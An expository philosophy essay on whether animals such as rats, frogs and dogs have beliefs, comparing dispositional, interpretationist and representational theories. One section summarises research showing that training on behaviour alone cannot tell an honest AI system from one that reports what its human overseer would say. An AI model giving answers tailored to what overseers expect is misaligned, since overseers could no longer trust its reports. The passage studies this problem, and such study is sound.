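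Marcus also held, though not always firmly, that nobody can believe something impossible, partly because such a belief couldn't guide anyone to a goal. Richard replies with a variation on Aesop's fable of the dog that sees its reflection while carrying meat across a stream. This dog has a routine for carrying two things: it puts one down, fetches the other, stacks them and picks up both. It puts its meat down on a plank so that it can fetch the meat it sees in the water. The meat it sees is the meat it is carrying, so the dog plans to leave a piece of meat in one place, fetch the same piece from another and carry off both. If planning to do something involves believing that one will do it, the dog believes something impossible without having been misled by language.

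The example is a problem for Marcus's definition because it is hard to say what behaviour would be appropriate if one piece of meat were in two places. Richard agrees with her that behavioural dispositions help explain what belief is, but he thinks it is a mistake to simply define belief in terms of them.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* considers the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to draw conclusions from it, such as that there is beer in the house, and the list of associated dispositions has no end. He compares a belief to a personality trait such as being smart, which nobody can fully list the dispositions for either. If a belief is a cluster of dispositions like this, the rat may have some of them. It goes to the left box and perhaps searches longer when it finds the box empty, but it may never conclude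 that there is food somewhere in the building. There may be no sharp answer to whether the rat has enough of the right dispositions to count as a believer.

### One choice, two beliefs

On Marcus's definition, what a belief leads a creature to do depends on what the creature wants. This makes it hard to read either one off a choice. Suppose the rat has two levers. One gives it 6 pellets for certain, and the other gives it 10 pellets if there is food in the left box and nothing otherwise. The rat is indifferent between them. In the standard theory of choice, a gamble like this is worth the value of the prize multiplied by the chooser's confidence of winning it. If p is the rat's confidence that the food is on the left, and v(n) is the value to it of n pellets, then:

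p × v(10) = v(6)

If value is proportional to the number of pellets, p is 6/10, or 0.6. But the rat may care less about each extra pellet as it fills up. If 10 pellets are worth only 7.5 to it, while 6 are still worth 6, p is 6/7.5, or 0.8. The same choice fits both a rat that is rather unsure where the food is and a rat that is fairly confident but values the extra pellets less.

More choices can help an experimenter find out which of the two rats she has. In his essay "Truth and Probability", Ramsey described a way to find someone's confidence without first knowing what the prizes are worth to them. Suppose the rat is equally happy to win 10 pellets if a lamp comes on or if it stays off, and doesn't otherwise care about the lamp. Then its confidence that the lamp will come on must be one half, whatever 10 pellets are worth to it. A chance to win 10 pellets if the lamp comes on is therefore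 worth half of v(10), and the experimenter could offer the rat a choice between that chance and smaller, certain meals.

The method assumes that the rat's choices fit the theory. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript he wrote in 1929, Ramsey stopped treating such probabilities as psychological measurements and read them as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. This suits the pattern view because the figure of 0.8 then describes how the rat's choices fit together and doesn't have to be found inside the rat.

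Degrees of confidence cause more trouble for success semantics. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida is 50 per cent confident in a proposition, and someone offers her a free bet that pays $500 if the proposition is false. She may well take the bet, which she would win only if the proposition is false. She would have the same reason to take it if she were 90 per cent sure that the proposition was true, so saying that she acted on her equal confidence that it was false does not solve the problem. A defender could appeal to what Ida would do if she were certain, but then the content of her belief would depend on actions that her actual degree of confidence might never produce.

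### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached belief through prediction. We can predict what something will do from the laws of physics or, as with an alarm clock, from what it is designed to do. With people and animals, we usually assume that they are rational, work out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and predict that they will act accordingly. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. List (2025) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

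The word "usefully" rules out cases such as Dennett's example of a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay where it is, but we could have predicted that anyway. With the rat, one belief and one desire predict many different movements. If the experimenter blocks the rat's usual path or puts the rat down in another corner, we can expect it to take a new route to the left box.

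List notes that Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer, which many people will find hard to accept. He suggests asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Dennett thought the patterns were real. He argued that Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body would still miss something if they didn't see that many quite different movements would all have placed the same order for shares.

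A common objection is that if this is all belief takes, even a thermostat has beliefs. It turns the boiler on when the room cools, as if it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. Dennett replied that a thermostat's "beliefs" have hardly any content. The same device, connected to a float and a valve, will control the water level in a tank, and nothing inside it will be about temperature any more. Now suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a camera that can spot shivering people, a way to be told how cold it is, some knowledge of winters in Winnipeg and the ability to order fuel. With each addition, the device becomes harder to move to another job without reorganising it, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of a room. Dennett thought that real belief does not suddenly appear at any point in this series.

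This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that belief must be all or nothing. But it leaves us calling the simplest thermostat a minimal believer, when we might prefer to say that it has no beliefs and that some later machine in the series has a few.

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that raises a different problem for the view. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

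We can imagine a mechanical rat controlled by a table that lists every possible history of sights, sounds and smells, with a movement beside each one. On Tuesday morning it runs to the left box because "left" is the entry for its history so far. It would do whatever the real rat would do in any situation, but it has no state that keeps track of the food.

Dennett replied that nobody could ever build such a machine, because the table would be too big. Suppose the mechanical rat can tell only ten situations apart and meets one each minute. To cover 100 minutes, its table needs an entry for each of 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that behaves this flexibly must do it some other way, for example by keeping track of a few important facts and using them to work out what to do. Dennett didn't think we should decide how to apply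 our concepts to real systems by considering a machine so far from anything possible in practice. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was asking what intelligence is.

Dennett's reply supports using the intentional stance as a test for belief, because if a creature is predictable in enough different ways, we have good reason to think it isn't using a table. The reply gives less support to his definition of belief, which the table rat would still satisfy. And if the test is reliable because flexible behaviour requires a certain inner organisation, it is natural to suspect that this organisation is part of what belief is, as those who take belief to be an inner representation hold.

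### Beliefs ascribed to artificial agents

Some recent work on artificial agents uses functional notions of belief like these. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They treat the system's beliefs as a causal model of how the variables in its environment affect one another and how probable their values are. In one example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining. Its answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model, given those measurements.

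An honest answer can therefore be wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. His call is honest but false, because his model of the linesmen is mistaken. On this definition, a system can make the same kind of error without having a concept of error.

Under certain conditions, such an agent's behavior determines what it believes. Friedl and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform nearly as well as possible however the environment changes. In almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, the agent's model must come close to the true causal structure. But the theorem assumes that the agent's goal is known. In the pellet example, this would be like already knowing what 10 pellets are worth to the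 rat.

Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns. Suppose developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. The result may be an honest system, which says whether the code is correct, or one that predicts what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both systems give the same answers in training. Their answers differ only on code with bugs that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system. Someone who thinks belief is a matter of dispositions can accept this, since the two systems have different dispositions, even though training never reveals the difference.

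Friedl and colleagues want to use common-sense ideas of belief and knowledge precisely, without claiming that AI systems have minds or are conscious. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model matched the question. List holds that free will requires states such as beliefs and desires, and argues that being made of mindless parts can't rule an AI system out, because humans are made of mindless cells. He aims to say what an artificial system would need, and doesn't try to settle whether any current system has it.

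## Belief as an inner state that can be false

Representationalists take a belief to be an inner state that represents the world and guides what the creature does. They would say that the rat controlled by Block's table has no beliefs, because nothing inside it keeps track of the food. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, traces this view to Ramsey and David Armstrong, who thought of beliefs as maps that we steer by.

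A map that shows a collapsed bridge as standing is wrong even if no one has noticed. But a paper map gets its meaning from the people who draw and read it, and no one drew the map in the rat's brain. Representationalists therefore have to explain what makes a state of the rat's brain about food in the left box, and what makes that state false when the food isn't there. If they can do so without assuming that the rat has any idea of falsehood, they have a reply to Davidson.

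### Why carrying information is not enough

The simplest explanation of what a state represents, that it represents whatever causes it, implies that no state can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Her state is wrong because it means *cat* and the thing in front of her is paper, an error philosophers call misrepresentation. But if a state represents whatever causes it, hers represents paper as well as cats, and she has made no mistake.

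The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a stricter idea of information. In his definition, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, sets out, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, although P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that the tank contains petrol only if, given the gauge's reading, the tank is certain to contain some.

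Dretske insisted on certainty partly because information could otherwise be lost as it was passed along. Suppose a probability of 0.91 were enough, and a message passed through two steps that each met that standard. The probability for the whole chain could be as low as 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, which would be too low to count as information. But if the probability has to be 1, information can't be false. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck.

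A belief can be false, so it can't just be a state that carries information. On Tuesday there is no food on the left, so nothing in the rat's head carries the information that there is. If the rat still believes there is, the content of its belief can't depend on what is in the box that morning.

The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In its pond, most such things are flies, but if an experimenter flicks a pellet past it, it snaps at the pellet too. We would naturally say that the frog took the pellet for a fly. But flies and pellets put the frog into the same state, so we need a reason not to say that the state means "fly or pellet", which would make the frog right. This is called the disjunction problem because the alternative meaning joins two possibilities with "or".

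The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. If Mick's stories about his childhood dog remind Scott of his own childhood cat, talk of dogs has caused a thought about a cat. A theory of content has to explain why Scott's thought doesn't mean "cat or talk of dogs".

Fodor offered his own solution in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. On this theory, mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Crumpled paper makes people think of cats only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, so would paper, but cats would still have it even if paper didn't. This is plausible for people, who can learn to tell paper from cats. It helps less with the frog, which responds to flies and pellets in the same way. Anything that stopped it responding to one would probably stop it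 responding to the other. The dependence doesn't run in only one direction, so the theory gives no reason to call the response to the pellet the mistake.

### Dretske on what a state is for

Dretske later answered that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A petrol gauge that has stuck at "full" no longer indicates how much petrol there is, but that is still its function, so its reading is wrong. An engineer gave the gauge this function. Dretske argued that learning can give a state of an animal's brain a function too.

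Stich explains the proposal with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that the rat can press for food. Pressing the bar delivers food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, indicates that the light is on. Before training, C has nothing to do with pressing the bar. During training, C comes to cause pressing because pressing brings food when the light is on. Learning has recruited C to cause pressing because of what C indicated, so indicating that the light is on is now C's function. Dretske would say that C represents the light as being on and, since it also guides what the rat does, that it is a belief or something close to one. If a reflection later triggers C while the light is off, the rat presses the bar and C is false.

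The rat needs no concept of error for this. The account also uses the content of C to help explain the rat's behavior, because the rat now presses the bar partly as a result of what C indicated during training.

Dretske appealed to learning because of a problem with simpler creatures. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north and so guide them down to sediment where there is little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the magnets are supposed to indicate. It is a mistake if they are supposed to indicate the way to low oxygen, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do accurately.

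In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature escapes this difficulty only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. An animal might find food by smell, then learn to find it by sound, and later by colour. No fixed list of cues could then be what its state means. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which closes the list. It also seems wrong that an animal whose eyes work from birth couldn't misperceive anything until it had learned something. Dretske later gave up learning as a condition for having content, but kept it as a condition for content that explains behaviour.

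Stich thinks that even learning leaves too many possible contents for C. In his version of the Skinner box, the experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and a second to connect the bar to the food dispenser. After training, C indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. It also indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich accepts that C isn't there to indicate this, but he can't see how to choose among the other contents. If a technician unplugs the dispenser and leaves the light working, C is true if it means that the light is on but false if it means that pressing the bar will produce food.

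He also describes birds that avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies and can't tell them from viceroys, which he calls harmless mimics. The state that makes a bird avoid these butterflies indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where there are plenty. Between these places, the viceroys gradually thin out, and Stich sees no principled point at which the content changes. It is unclear whether a bird there makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy.

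Dretske's insistence on certainty creates a further difficulty. If a reflection triggers C even once during training, C doesn't strictly indicate the light, so training can't recruit C for indicating it. Fodor doubted that animals' learning conditions are ever free of such false triggers. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

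### Millikan on what made past uses succeed

Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require a reliable indicator. A thing's proper function, in her terms, is roughly what things of its type have done that explains why the type still exists. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of blinking when something comes close to the eye. Most of these blinks are unnecessary, but the reflex has survived because a few of them keep something out. In the same way, a kind of state can perform its function often enough to survive even if it is usually wrong.

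To find out what a state represents, Millikan looks at whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the other beavers, which dive for cover. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Frogs still have this system because it fed their ancestors, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. So the state means that there is frog food where the frog snaps, and it is false when the frog snaps at the pellet.

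Davidson allowed that an observer can call an animal's behaviour a mistake, but only by the observer's own standards. Millikan takes the standard from the animal's history instead. A pineal gland that secretes no melatonin is failing to do what pineal glands are for, and this was true before anyone knew what they were for. She means that glands of this type survived because others secreted melatonin, not that this one ought to do better.

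Natural selection has never favoured the particular state the rat was in on Monday night, but Millikan's theory can still cover it. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching its surroundings, and whatever colour it produces has the function of hiding the chameleon there, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before. Similarly, if the rat's memory has the function of leading it to food, a particular setting of that memory does its job in the normal way only if the food is where that setting sends the rat. The rat's memory sends it to the left box, so this condition was true on Monday, when the food was there, but is false on Tuesday.

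The theory may make contents too detailed. Snapping helped frogs only when the fly wasn't carrying a disease and no crow was nearby to eat the frog, so the theory might imply that the frog's state means "healthy food with no crow nearby". The locked cupboard raised a similar problem for success semantics. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions, such as gravity and oxygen, by restricting content to conditions that normally vary with the state. She might exclude crows in a similar way, since they come and go regardless of what the frog's eyes are doing, but it is harder to see where to stop excluding conditions.

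### Rival contents with the same history

A more serious worry is that the same history of selection fits more than one account of what the frog's state represents. Karen Neander, another defender of function-based theories, argued that it represents something small, dark and moving. Frogs' eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured eyes that did. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Her account still allows for mistakes, because a frog with certain brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

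Millikan and Neander can agree on everything that happened to the frog's ancestors. Detecting small dark things helped frogs eat, and eating helped them reproduce, so both steps contributed to the survival of the system. This history alone doesn't determine which step the state is about.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to make Millikan's choice look implausible. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly go to it. On Millikan's theory, the state they are in when they see red means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though they may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red". Millikan accepts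 the consequence and replies that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, she argues, a tortoise could never represent food as food, because nobody can see that something is nutritious.

The same dispute arises over the rat's memory. Where the rat last ate determines how the memory is set, but the memory's usefulness depends on where the food is now. If Neander's approach extends from perception to memory, the setting may mean "I last ate on the left", which is still true on Tuesday. On Millikan's theory it means that there is food on the left, which is false. Millikan's answer seems better here, because a memory of past meals is useful to the rat only as a guide to the next one. But that reason appeals to what the memory is useful for, which already favours her theory.

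Philosophers have proposed many other ways to choose between rival contents, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an undated blog post, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had solved the disjunction problem, though its author thought the theories had made important progress. David Papineau, who developed a theory like Millikan's at about the same time, accepts that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. That may be harmless for frogs, but if the rat's state is indeterminate in this way, there may be no answer to whether it was wrong on Tuesday.

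Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for errors that happen every time, because they hold that the conditions a state tracks determine its content. For example, perhaps nothing is really coloured, and our experience of colour has always misled us in the same way.

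Another objection is that theories like Millikan's deny beliefs to creatures with no history. Suppose that on Monday night a chance collision of particles produces an exact copy of the rat, and in the morning the copy runs to the left box. Its brain is in the same state as the real rat's, but neither evolution nor learning put it there. On a theory like Millikan's, the copy isn't wrong about the food, because its state has no function and so no content. Davidson's version of the case is Swampman, an accidental copy of Davidson, and many people find it hard to accept that Swampman would have no thoughts.

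Defenders compare belief to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition wouldn't be water, and perhaps a state that resembles a belief but has the wrong history isn't a belief. The comparison helps only if there is independent reason to think that history determines what counts as a belief, as composition determines what counts as water. The objection matters less for actual animals, since they all have histories. If learning can create functions, as Dretske thought, even the copied rat could begin to acquire beliefs as soon as it started to learn.

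### What separates belief from simpler states

Even if the frog's state can be false, it is odd to call it a belief, because as far as we know it only makes the frog snap. To describe states of this kind, Millikan starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong if it is an inventory, but the contents are wrong if it is a shopping list that someone was meant to follow. Millikan calls the first use descriptive and the second directive, and argues that some representations are both at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

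For example, the descriptive content of a hen's food call is that there is food here now, and its directive content is to come and eat. The chicks go where the call comes from, without needing to form a belief about the food, recall that they are hungry and work out what to do. Millikan treats the honeybee's dance in the same way. There is evidence that the dance leads other bees to mark the nectar on an inner map, but if they only ever use the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is also both descriptive and directive.

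A belief, by contrast, only describes. Someone's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard doesn't direct her to act until it combines with a desire, such as the desire to stay dry. She may also use it to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. So a creature with beliefs must be able to make at least simple practical inferences, and may be able to store facts it has no immediate use for. Millikan expects beliefs to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu states, which she thinks people still have. An intention to go to the dentist, for example, both directs what someone will do and gives her information about which afternoon she won't be free.

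This suggests a test for the rat. If its memory of the food can only send it left, the memory is like the bee's mark. If the same memory sends the rat left when it is hungry, but keeps it away when it is full and wants to avoid bigger rats, the memory functions as a belief.

Two recent criticisms concern how Millikan distinguishes kinds of representation. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are both descriptive and directive, then the core of Millikan's theory implies that *all* representations are, which would leave no purely descriptive beliefs. Ward (2026) sets a stricter test for directive states, which must help bring about an outcome as conditions vary without being tied to any particular behaviour, and concludes that we should attribute them much more sparingly. Neither criticism removes the difference between a state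 that always leads to one response and a state that can combine with many different desires. That difference lies in how a creature uses the state, and it would remain even if Millikan's description of it had to change.

Tyler Burge distinguished perception from both reflex and belief in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). A bacterium can be sensitive to a chemical without perceiving anything. Perception, he argued, involves constancies, which are capacities to track a feature of the world while its effects on the senses change. When a rat runs towards a box, from one metre away to half a metre, the box's image on its retina becomes about twice as wide. If the rat's visual system still treats the box as the same size, the rat is perceiving the size of the box itself. That perception can be accurate or inaccurate, but Burge held that it is more like the phrase "that large box" than the sentence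 "that box is large", and so isn't propositional.

Burge thought philosophers such as Davidson asked too much of perceivers, because an animal can perceive an objective world without having any idea of objectivity. But he didn't think accuracy was just a matter of biological function, since what helps an animal survive can differ from what is accurate. For example, a rabbit that flees from every shadow may be more likely to survive, even though it often mistakes harmless shadows for predators.

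If Burge is right, a state can be accurate or inaccurate without being a belief, so a representationalist needs more than misrepresentation to show that the rat believes something. Davidson's defenders can use this distinction. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* proposes a modest function-based theory on which simple responses have content but no truth conditions, and uses it to support Davidson's account of concepts. On that view, the frog's state can fail to perform its function without being false. But this is hard to maintain for the rat's memory of where food is, which works with different desires and is useful only when the food is there, because the memory's truth condition is then part of the explanation of how the rat finds food.

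### Sentences and maps

Fodor held that belief also requires a language of thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he took thinking to be a computational process that works on mental representations. These are built from parts, as sentences are. On this view, to believe that there is food in the left box is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored in a way that lets it guide inference and action.

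The parts explain how people can think things they have never thought before. "Rover attacked Fluff" and "Fluff attacked Rover" use the same words in a different order, and someone who can think one can normally think the other. Parts also help theories that explain a mental state's content by its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance round a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has had this desire before, so it can't owe its content to its own past successes, but the ideas of dancing, trees and carrots may each have a suitable history.

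Starzak and Newen report that philosophers who follow Fodor regard his theory as consistent with animal belief. Others take animals' lack of speech to show that they have no inner language either. Fodor's theory doesn't establish whether rats have an inner language, which is a question about their brains.

Elisabeth Camp and José Luis Bermúdez have suggested that some animals' beliefs are more like maps or diagrams than sentences. Like a sentence, a map has parts that combine by rules, but it represents places by the positions of its marks. A map of five landmarks gives the distances between ten pairs of them. Moving one landmark on the map changes four of these distances at once, whereas a creature that stored each distance in a separate sentence would have to correct four sentences. A map is therefore more useful than a set of sentences to an animal that mostly needs to find its way around.

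Sentences are better than maps for representing many other things. It is hard to see how an ordinary map could show that if the light is on, pressing the bar brings food, or that there has never been a cat here. Starzak and Newen say that on these accounts animals can't have beliefs about beliefs, and can't make logical inferences because their representations lack the structure of sentences. A map-using rat would then have beliefs without a concept of belief, which Davidson thought impossible.

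But a map-user might do some things that look like logic. Suppose the rat knows that food is in exactly one of two boxes, and its map gives each box a probability of 0.5. When the rat finds the left box empty, it sets that probability to 0 and raises the other to 1, so that they still add up to 1. It has reached the same conclusion that a sentence-user would reach from "left or right" and "not left". To find out which format the rat uses, an experimenter would need to test whether it can draw the same inference about things it can't put on a map.

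### Two marks of belief in other species

In *The Lower Bounds of Belief*, a talk for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Nicolas Porot asks which animals lack beliefs. He thinks it is almost trivial that some animals have them. The first of his two marks of belief is that at least some of an animal's representations have a language-like structure. The second is that the animal forms, stores and updates these representations in ways similar to how people handle beliefs.

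For the first, Porot points to evidence of logical inference and abstract representation in several species, including tentative evidence of the latter in bees. For the second, he suggests looking for features of human psychology such as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to change their attitudes to fit what they have done. People value a reward more if they had to work hard for it, and after choosing between two things they like equally, they think less of the one they rejected. Researchers have found both effects in other species. Porot adds that passing a test of whether it understands another's false belief is excellent evidence that an animal has beliefs itself, even if its beliefs are only about what the other can see or will do.

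He concludes that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, but that there is no sharp lower limit. A species may have some of the features that make up a mark and lack others.

Porot admits that his approach is open to a charge that Block called chauvinism, since it measures other minds against our own. An animal whose states functioned as beliefs but had a different format, or followed different psychological laws, wouldn't count as having beliefs. He replies that belief is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whether or not we have a word for it. It is reasonable to start with humans because we know the human case best, and research on other animals may later lead us to broaden our idea of belief.

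This is a good defence of the marks as evidence, but a weaker one if failing to show them is meant to count against an animal. A species that didn't think less of what it had rejected would be less like us, but it might be handling its beliefs more sensibly than we do. The first mark also needs more argument. Porot says that "propositional representations make propositional attitudes", but if a proposition is a set of possible worlds, a map can express one by ruling some of those worlds out. A rat that found its food by an inner map, and used the map to act on many different desires, would lack the first mark, but that would give us little reason to deny that it had beliefs.

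## Whether a belief can have a definite content without words

If the rat finds its food with an inner map, we might say it believes that the food is in the left box, but those words are ours and may not fit. To the rat, a box may just be somewhere to push its nose in. Some philosophers argue that if there is no correct way to say what the rat believes, there may be nothing that it believes.

### The oak, the maple and the oldest tree in sight

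The best-known example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm's "Thoughtless Brutes". A dog is chasing a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple instead. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it paws at the oak and barks up at it. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would be right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, he accepted that a dog can't entertain the thought "the cat is in the tree", but didn't see that as a reason to doubt that it *thinks* the cat is in the tree.

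Davidson took up the story in *Rational Animals*. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it think the cat went up the same tree as last time? Davidson found it hard to make sense of these questions.

These questions make sense when we ask them about a person. The woman at the window may think that the cat went up the oak without thinking that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she thinks the beech is older. Philosophers call reports like these opaque. Replacing one description in an opaque report with another description of the same thing can make a true report false, because the report is supposed to capture how the believer thinks of that thing. In the encyclopedia's example, Sam can believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did,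 although they were the same man.

We can't question a dog about its beliefs the way we can question Sam about postmasters. Couto imagines that Fido wags his tail because his owner, the President of the United States, is home. The tail-wagging fits "Fido believes that his owner is home" and "Fido believes that the President is in the White House" equally well. Davidson thought only speech could justify distinctions this fine.

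Behaviour can sometimes justify an opaque report of a belief, even when the believer has no words. Suppose a dog greets its owner every evening but growls at him when he comes up the path in a motorcycle helmet. Once he is close enough to smell, it stops growling and wags its tail. The dog seems to have two ways of recognising one man, and for a few seconds it didn't connect them. "The dog thinks its owner is on the path" would have been a bad report of its belief while it growled, even though the man on the path was its owner. Opaque reports are meant to capture this sort of difference.

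The same approach answers Davidson's question about the oldest tree. If nothing the dog ever does depends on the ages of trees, it doesn't think of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. That leaves "that oak", "that tree" and "that tall thing one can climb", which are harder to choose between.

### What Fido doesn't know about bones

Davidson also argued that a belief has its content only because of its place among many other beliefs, a view called holism. To have a belief about a tree, he thought, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No particular one of these is required, but with too few of them there would be no reason to say that the belief was about a tree. Similarly, he questioned whether people in the ancient world who supposedly believed that the earth was flat were really thinking about the earth, if they didn't know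 that it was a large, cool body circling a hot star.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives a similar argument about Fido, a dog that sees his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. Stich thinks we should hesitate to say that Fido has beliefs about bones, even though it seems obvious that he believes one is buried there. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He wouldn't be interested in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he might happily chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein. Nobody could explain to him what was wrong with it. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones either.

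According to Stich, further research would not solve the problem. Suppose psychologists could list exactly which shapes, textures and combinations of organic molecules make Fido treat something as a bone. They would know what Fido's concept applies to, but they still couldn't say what he believes. "There is a bone in front of me" would be wrong for the reasons already given. "There is an object with this shape and these molecules in front of me" would be worse, since only someone who knew some geometry and chemistry could believe that.

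Stich requires the believer to share many of *our* beliefs, whereas Davidson requires many true ones. Both requirements could exclude too much. No two people have the same beliefs about bones, and if every difference changed the content, no two people could believe the same thing about a bone. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers think this refutes Davidson's kind of holism. Stich and Davidson can reply that they require only *enough* other beliefs, but neither gives a reason to think that a dog has too few.

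Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, point out that we are much less strict about ascribing beliefs to children than to animals. For example, a three-year-old believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow and starts painting him a picture. She couldn't say what an uncle is, but ascribing this belief to her still explains the painting, because we adjust for what three-year-olds generally understand.

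### Does a belief need an exact report?

With these examples in place, we can set out the argument against animal beliefs in three steps:

- Whoever has a belief believes something in particular.
- No English sentence states exactly what the dog believes.
- So the dog has no beliefs.

The conclusion depends on the further premise that a state has content only if some English sentence states that content exactly. The fact that sentences have definite contents doesn't support this premise, because other things might have them too.

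A sketch map can have a content that English can only approximate. Suppose someone draws the way to her house, with a bend in the lane just after the church. The map can be wrong about the bend, but no sentence of ordinary length gives the exact shape she drew. "The lane bends left after the church" leaves out how sharply it bends, and "the lane turns through 40 degrees" is more exact than her drawing.

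Stich considers resisting the argument in a different way, by allowing beliefs without any content we can specify. He imagines a defender of animal beliefs who gives the example of a scientist in the distant future explaining the accepted theory of the day to her students. If her theory is different enough from anything we know, no sentence of ours could express what she believes, but it would be perverse to conclude that she believes nothing. Stich adds that if states counted as beliefs only when we could report them, the line between beliefs and other states would depend on how much a creature's beliefs resembled ours, and a science of behaviour would have no use for such a line.

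Stich nevertheless sees a serious problem with accepting beliefs that nobody can report. He calls them contentless, which comes close to assuming the premise, and argues that if we can't say what someone believes, we can't say under what conditions the belief would be true. We also lose most of the idea of rationality, which is largely a matter of moving from truths to further truths. He concludes that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs, because Fido's states work like beliefs but have no content we can specify. He ends by paraphrasing his young son's answer, that they do a little bit and don't a little bit.

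The example of Malcolm's dog suggests that being unable to specify a belief's exact content is a smaller problem than Stich thinks. We may be unable to tell whether the dog believes "the cat is up that oak", "the cat is up that tree" or "the cat is up that tall thing". But the cat is up the maple, so all three are false. "The cat is up *a* tree" would be true, but it wouldn't explain why the dog is pawing at this trunk. So we can know that the dog is wrong without knowing exactly how it thinks of the oak.

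This doesn't always work. If Fido digs up the plastic bone, "there is a bone here" is false but "there is something good to chew here" may be true. Unless we can find out which is closer to what Fido believes, there may be no answer to whether he has made a mistake. But a belief can lack a truth value in some unusual situations and still have one in most situations.

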